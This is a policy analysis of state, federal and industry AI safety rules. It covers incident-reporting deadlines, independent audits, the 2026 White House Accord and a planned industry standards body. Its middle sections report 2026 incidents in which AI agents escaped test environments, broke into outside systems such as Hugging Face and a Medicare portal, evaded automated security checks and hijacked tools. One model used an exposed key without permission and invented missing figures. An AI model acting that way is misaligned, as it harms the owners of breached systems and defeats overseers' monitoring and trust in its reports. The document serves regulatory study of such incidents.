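Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the act was originally a different kind of law, and that the March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

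The main difference for developers is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a marked departure from California's law. Under New York's deadline, Larkfield would have to report before it fully understood what had happened. That is reasonable if other companies are exposed to the same flaw, but the early reports will contain more mistakes.

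New York also has a dedicated regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office can adopt rules to implement the law. California's emergency office has only a narrow power of this kind, to accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. New York's office could perhaps specify how much detail a risk summary needs without new legislation, which matters because AI statutes become outdated quickly.

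Lawyers disagree about who enforces the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Department of Financial Services has broad enforcement authority, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the attorney general has exclusive enforcement authority in all three states. Both agree that someone in New York will review developers' submissions full time.

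### The Illinois audit

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

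The Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Its whistleblower protections and requirement to make disclosures to the state take effect in January 2027. Frameworks and audits become mandatory for large developers a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise needed for the audits.

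Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sets out how the audit works. Each year, Larkfield must hire an independent third party that has suitable expertise, is free from specified conflicts of interest, and follows generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor examines four things:

- whether Larkfield has substantially complied with the Act;
- its internal controls and governance;
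- any material departure from what the Act requires;
- improvements to recommend, where appropriate.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the report shows that Larkfield skipped a promised review before using Heron internally, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

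This improves on California's law because someone will look at the company's records even if nobody has complained. But Larkfield chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in embedded evaluations. The audit is also only annual, so if Larkfield releases Heron in February and the auditor arrives in December, the public may not learn of a skipped test until customers have used the model for most of a year.

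Cooley also warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and be used as evidence in court. Audits are partly meant to serve these purposes, but a company that takes the warning seriously may write its framework so loosely that an auditor can't find a breach.

### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to test its model Heron on 200 simulated break-ins before release, and to add extra safeguards if Heron completes at least 80 per cent of them. Heron completes 70 per cent, and Larkfield releases it without the extra safeguards.

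An auditor checking compliance will confirm from the logs that Larkfield ran all 200 tests and reported the score correctly, and will find nothing wrong. If the auditor's job is instead to check adequacy, they will ask why the threshold is 80 per cent, whether the simulations resemble real networks, and whether a skilled attacker could get more out of Heron than Larkfield's testers did. They might conclude that the safeguards should start at 50 per cent, which would mean that Larkfield released a dangerous model even though it kept its commitments.

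Suppose a rival promises to install safeguards once its model completes 50 per cent of the tests, and the model, like Larkfield's, completes 70 per cent. The rival installs most of the safeguards but misses its deadline for the last one. It fails a compliance audit and Larkfield passes, although the rival's model is safer. If auditors check only compliance, developers are most likely to pass when they promise little.

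The main statutory test in the Illinois audit is whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which lets developers set their own thresholds. Cooley also expects auditors to verify whether safeguards work, which is partly a question of adequacy.

Auditing adequacy is much harder. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted accounting rules, but there is no accepted rule for how many simulated break-ins are too many. Without one, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about Heron, and Larkfield would hire the more lenient. A fixed rule could also be wrong, like Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer. Still, some judgments don't need precise science. An auditor could reasonably reject a framework with no thresholds, or tests that give the model one attempt when an attacker would have hundreds. Auditing against a short list of minimum requirements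 like these seems feasible now, provided someone other than the developer writes it.

### California's auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a category of state-approved evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has said that evaluators' contracts with the companies whose products they assess can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)).

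From January 2029, California will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that they can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

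Each report must cover the audit's scope and results, remedies for any deficiencies, the audit's limitations, and whether the company complied with its internal safety standards.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Under this weaker rule, an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

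SB 813 creates a higher tier, called independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must judge applicants on their ability to assess an AI model's risks, their technical staff and their independence. The organisations may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency had until 2028 to write the criteria, but Newsom's September order moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027.

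Organisations with these skills could judge whether a framework is adequate, but SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance. The final definition covers only compliance with state law.

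SB 813 gives developers who voluntarily pay for verification one small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can take the audit into account, but the audit doesn't create a presumption that the company was careful, and the court can still hold the company liable.

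The clause might even hurt a company, because it mentions performing an audit but not passing one. If an auditor told Larkfield that its threshold was too high and Larkfield ignored the advice, the victim's lawyers would want the court to see the report. According to Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The uncertainty has an advantage, because guaranteed protection would have made the most lenient auditor the most valuable to developers. But it also gives developers little reason to invite scrutiny they could avoid.

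The governor's expert group, whose members include Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on why developers underinvest in safety, wants to go further. On 18 November it recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). It also proposed a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. Baseline standards would let an auditor compare Larkfield's 80 per cent threshold with a standard Larkfield hadn't written. These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation.

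### Do the state laws form a patchwork?

Companies and their lawyers often object that a separate AI law in every state would make developers spend more on compliance without making them any safer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois Act as an addition to an "emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's rules "another unique state standard".

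The texts don't give this objection much support so far. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the scope and substance of the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The main differences fit into a small table:

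| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration-style disclosures and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Larkfield can obey all three states' laws at once without building a different product for each, so it avoids the largest costs that a patchwork of laws can impose. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. The framework it writes for California should mostly work for New York, and the Illinois audit doesn't break any other state's rules. Larkfield will have to file extra forms and pay fees and an auditor, which a company with $2 billion in revenue can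 afford. A small start-up would struggle more, but the heaviest duties don't apply to it.

The laws also limit duplication. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. SB 813 requires the agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable, so an audit for Illinois might count in California too.

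The objection could become stronger, because New York's office can write detailed rules and California may set baseline standards of its own. Suppose California required ten attempts at each simulated break-in, and New York required fifty on a different set of networks. Larkfield would have to run both sets of tests, and the results wouldn't be comparable. More states could pass laws, and not all of them will copy California's. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Connecticut has already chosen a narrower law about internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

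The states could avoid most of this by adopting one technical protocol and accepting each other's audits. Congress could also replace their laws with a single federal one. That would reduce the paperwork, but it would make the public safer only if the federal rules were at least as demanding.

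## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were reported

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of their training or test environments, and some broke into other people's computer systems. None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone. They are still a good test of the reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union, because the people affected often waited weeks or months to hear what had happened.

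### Four incidents and their dates

In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

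On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Engadget reported the disclosure, and Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, traced the misconfigured tests back to April.

Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had failed to contain a model during a test in May. Fladgate lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that confirmed such failures.

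| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 23 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection; OpenAI came forward on 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
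| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | — | — | 30 July |
| Test in May (Google) | May | By September | — | — | September |

A dash marks an unconfirmed date.

The Medicare notice came 84 days after the agent got in, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI took about 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A law requiring OpenAI to tell the agency as soon as it found the breach would have removed only those 29 days.

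OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were behind the breach nine days after it began, but within about a day of the alert that led OpenAI to discover the link. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest case at least 91 days after it happened, and of Google's after at least three months.

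The Australian government caused some of the Medicare delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, and didn't tell the prime minister's office until the 19th. Its security chief also planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without the agency's consent.

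OpenAI was much quicker to report a flaw in another company's software. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal tool made by JFrog, and they told JFrog about the flaw the next day. The software industry has long had norms for reporting such flaws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that AI incidents need similar norms and that OpenAI should have told Australia much sooner (*The Straits Times' OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*).

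### Would the laws have required a report?

California's SB 53 was in force during all four incidents, but the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nothing suggests the attack caused any of these.

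The best argument that the attack was reportable is that it fits the remaining category, a model's deception of its developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. However, the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception.

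California's legislators had narrowed the definition through amendments that limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law does allow for incidents inside companies, since a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But the report goes to the state, not to the victim, so even if the Medicare breach had qualified, reporting it wouldn't have alerted Services Australia that its portal needed fixing.

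New York's RAISE Act will take effect too late to cover any of these cases. It will probably leave a similar gap because it shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its shorter reporting deadline won't help if a developer has no duty to report the incident.

The EU code, which all three companies have signed, comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI says an internal research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the case for reporting is stronger if that model was already on the market in Europe.

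The AI Office couldn't punish breaches until 2 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their July disclosures. OpenAI recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, when those powers were in force, but that case is legally weaker because it involved an internal agent and an Australian victim that considered the impact low.

If each incident had qualified, the deadlines would have been as follows:

| Incident | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
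|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, counted from 20 July | Not reportable, according to the state; otherwise due 4 August | Not in force; otherwise due 23 July | Probably reportable if a model on the EU market took part; due 25 July |
| Medicare, counted from 12 August | Probably not reportable; otherwise due 27 August | Not in force; otherwise due 15 August | Doubtful; otherwise due 17 August |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Probably not reportable without injury or deception of the developer; 15 days from discovery | Not in force; otherwise 72 hours | Possibly reportable if a breach was serious and the model was on the EU market; five days from awareness |
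| Google's May test | Probably not reportable without injury or deception of the developer; 15 days from discovery | Not in force; otherwise 72 hours | Reportable only if the test led to serious harm and the model was on the EU market; the deadline depends on the harm |

Under the most lenient reading of the EU code, OpenAI's email to Australia would have been 24 days late, although the code would have required a report to Brussels, not Australia.

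### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings that none of these rules would clearly have required a developer to report. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the JFrog tool. The responders took the tool offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

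These were near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but didn't. If the law had required OpenAI to report them within 72 hours, a report on the late-May escape would have been due around the end of that month, almost three weeks before the Medicare breach. A report on the 5 July takeover would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, the second report would not have been due until 20 July, the day OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents.

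An official who had read a report might have asked why the tests were running again. OpenAI's own leaders might have asked too, since its technical report says that the people responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. But a report doesn't stop an agent by itself, and the warnings look clearer in hindsight.

A definition based on deaths or large losses misses these warnings because the outcome can depend on luck. The agents at Hugging Face had gained administrator-level control of part of its systems, but their goal was to get test answers. With the same access and a different goal, they could have done far more damage, and California would have required a report only if they had.

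### OpenAI's voluntary reports

In September, OpenAI began publishing reports on misaligned behaviour that falls short of a security breach. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties.

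The first six reports had taken longer than that to come out. They were published on 16 September, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August for several of the incidents, so those delays ranged from 38 to 114 days. In one of the May cases, a model had used an exposed access key without permission and then made up the figures it couldn't find.

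The new schedule should speed up reports like these, but it sets no firm deadline for the cases that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI says it contacts affected organisations as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but it decides how much confidence it needs. In the Medicare case, it took 29 days to send an email.

OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI may be right about the harm, but the wiki's owner would presumably still have wanted to know.

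### What aviation does with near misses

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, so the people who read the reports don't work for the regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details, warns those who can fix a hazard, and adds reports to a public database. The regulator doesn't use the reports to punish the people who file them. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes aren't protected.

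The system exists partly because one airline's warning didn't reach another. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble containing models in the spring of 2026, but the public didn't hear about it until the summer and autumn. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which gave them a way to warn each other, but using it was voluntary. If a neutral body removed the details an attacker could use and passed on the rest, smaller developers would get the same warning.

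Other parts of aviation's reporting system don't transfer well to AI. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare case only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. Removing the name from a report keeps a pilot anonymous among thousands, but readers could probably guess which of half a dozen AI companies had written one.

Protection from punishment is harder to justify for a company than for an individual. A developer that could avoid a fine by reporting an incident would have less reason to secure its tests. The on-call employee who let the test continue on 27 June is more like a pilot, and a rule could protect staff who report mistakes without protecting the company. Incidents also can't be kept confidential from the victims, because Hugging Face and Services Australia needed to know which systems to repair.

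### What the incidents support in a reporting rule

The cases support a near-miss category defined by what the agent did rather than by whether it caused harm. A developer would have to report when an agent escaped its test environment, took control of a system it wasn't supposed to, or entered somebody else's system without permission. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 is narrower and covers only conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information. It should cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, but perhaps not the German wiki incident or an escape that hadn't yet reached anyone else.

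The main objection to such a category is that it would produce too many reports. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds. No state office could read that many urgent reports. Developers could report escapes and outside intrusions individually and send regular counts of the rest, with a few examples. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California has to decide early how to sort incident information.

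Rules need a deadline for notifying victims that is separate from the deadline for notifying regulators. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, and anybody else who found the flaw could have used it then. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear about an incident, while others want to know at once. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both, and the EU code already does this for reports to the AI Office. A rule should also specify who receives the notice. Governments would have to name a contact who reads it promptly, since an email sent on time can still go to the wrong mailbox.

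The evidence that sharing reports among developers would help is weaker, because nobody knows whether a warning from Anthropic in April would have changed OpenAI's tests in May. But sending one would have taken little effort, and the companies were running similar tests on similar agents.

A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer some reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old runs. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its review had found a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials on other services, but nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. By 12 August, it had added the Medicare case to its records.

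A law could require developers to monitor training and tests as they happen and to search old records after a serious incident. It could also count the reporting deadline from when reasonable monitoring would have found the problem. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for, but a day would have been enough time to stop the test.

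## The White House Accord and the planned industry standards body

After the agent incidents of 2026, the largest American developers offered to regulate themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page pledge at the White House on how they would control and check their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

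### What the six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise signed by President Trump and six executives: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

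The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, has four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
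- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text adds that it may eventually make sense to put these steps into law.

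Much of the Accord describes what companies should do, but it ends with the firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". It sets no deadlines or penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer by granting access as broad as METR's at Anthropic, or by having a consultant visit for three weeks.

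The first layer addresses the right problem, since the summer's agents did what it is meant to prevent. But none of the four layers requires a company to tell anyone outside the company when its controls fail. If the Accord had been in force in June, OpenAI could have followed it and still taken 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

Most of the Accord's signatories promised things they already did or had announced. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators, and Meta had announced its board review in August. The Accord may require more of xAI and Nvidia, whose safety frameworks had more gaps in METR's comparison.

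Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

Trump said the Accord was "morally binding", but it may also have some legal force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that because the companies made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish those that break them.

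The FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that a customer lost money.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, had signed the Accord, advertised this to hospitals that were considering its model Heron, and never hired an outside auditor. The Commission would have a good case, because the claim was specific and false and a hospital would reasonably care about it.

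The penalty would be weak at first, because the Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company from repeating the deception, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

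The maximum fine for breaking an order is roughly $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. If Larkfield spent a year ignoring an order to hire an auditor, the fine could reach about $19 million, or 1 per cent of its revenue. The Commission could ask for much more if it counted a violation for every customer.

Deception law works best against precise claims, and the Accord makes few of them. The Commission could prove that a company lacked an outside auditor or a board committee, but it would struggle to prove that internal controls were not "robust", because the Accord doesn't define the word. If one of Larkfield's agents escaped despite a serious effort to contain it, the company could reply that it had promised to have controls, not that they would never fail.

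A company can also protect itself by promising less. Anthropic's roadmap goals are expressly non-binding, so it would be difficult to accuse the company of deception if it missed one. A signatory could publicly withdraw from the Accord and avoid liability for later conduct. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little, and so does California's SB 53. A developer that never signed has made no promise under the Accord, but the Commission could still act if its conduct was unfair to consumers.

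The Cato Institute worries mainly that the government would have too much discretion. The Accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or whether officials might use other tools, such as export controls, against a company that falls short. The criticism is fair, because companies can't plan around an undefined duty and an administration could selectively enforce it against developers it dislikes.

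The Commission is investigating the industry and began weeks before the Accord. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the investigation included Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly covers how companies disclosed and contained their agent incidents. If a case follows, the companies' earlier public statements about safety may matter more than the Accord because they are more detailed.

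### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in a second round that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

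These companies promised to test models with outside help before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and let third parties report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on major social problems.

The 2023 list covers more subjects than the Accord, including publication and the protection of weights, which the Accord's four layers leave out. The Accord is stronger on internal oversight, because the 2023 list didn't require a board committee or a separate team to check the controls.

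*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke each of the eight commitments into criteria and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The low scores show that most signatories gave the public little evidence that they had kept their promise to protect model weights. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study counted only public evidence and security teams have good reason not to describe their defences. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, might have done most of the things it got credit for anyway.

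The Accord would be harder to score this way, because a company can comply without publishing anything. An outsider could check that an auditor and a board committee exist, but not what they found.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

The planned standards body is more ambitious than the Accord, and its founders chose a demanding model, FINRA. FINRA is a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation funded mainly by the firms it regulates, but it depends on federal law at almost every step.

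Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA writes detailed rules for them, such as what a broker must find out about a customer before recommending an investment. It must file its proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which publishes them for comment and can reject them.

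FINRA's staff inspect each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can bar brokers from the industry if they refuse to answer.

If FINRA's staff find a breach, they can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private body can use government power on its own. A compulsory AI regulator would probably need similar supervision.

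Even with compulsory membership and federal supervision, FINRA makes serious mistakes. Its own 2009 review found that it had failed to follow up properly on several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. Those arrangements made it possible to catch him, but only if someone acted on the complaints.

One stock exchange is already trying to use this system for AI. Exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations that file their rules with the SEC. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced on 1 December that the exchange wanted to require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. An exchange can impose such rules only on companies that list their shares there, so a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere. But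 a federal agency will review the proposal, and the AI companies' own plan currently includes no such review.

### From a federal regulator to an industry body

Google proposed a body like FINRA in June 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before public release. The proposals called for a review up to 30 days beforehand. Hassabis wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), because the body would have to hire excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. He is probably right about the cost, since a body that couldn't match the developers' staff or computing power might miss abilities that the developers' own testers had found.

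A 30-day review would give testers slightly longer than the 20 business days the EU code suggests for most evaluations. But it would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

For a while, the idea seemed likely to get government backing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested on 23 July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, and argued that its success would depend on design choices then being made. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

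Accounts of why the draft failed differ slightly. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. These accounts could both be true. Within weeks, Zuckerberg and Huang had signed the Accord, which does not provide for a federal regulator.

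The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

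According to 李, the Authority would mainly support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. These are sensible choices. The summer's incidents showed how much the reporting rules left out, and Illinois will need qualified auditors from 2028.

The planners hadn't settled whether the Authority would also test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted it had enough resources. Others might reasonably ask why the companies don't press for a larger CAISI instead of building a second tester that they would pay for.

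The candidates to lead the Authority included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The planners hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both have ties that the Authority would have to manage. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, and would presumably want the Authority's accreditation. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

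In early December 2026 the Authority still appeared to be only a plan. One unreliable report says it is already running, but no announcement from the three companies supports that. Hassabis may now have more time for it. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that he stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, remains chair of Google DeepMind, and plans to spend more time on policy.

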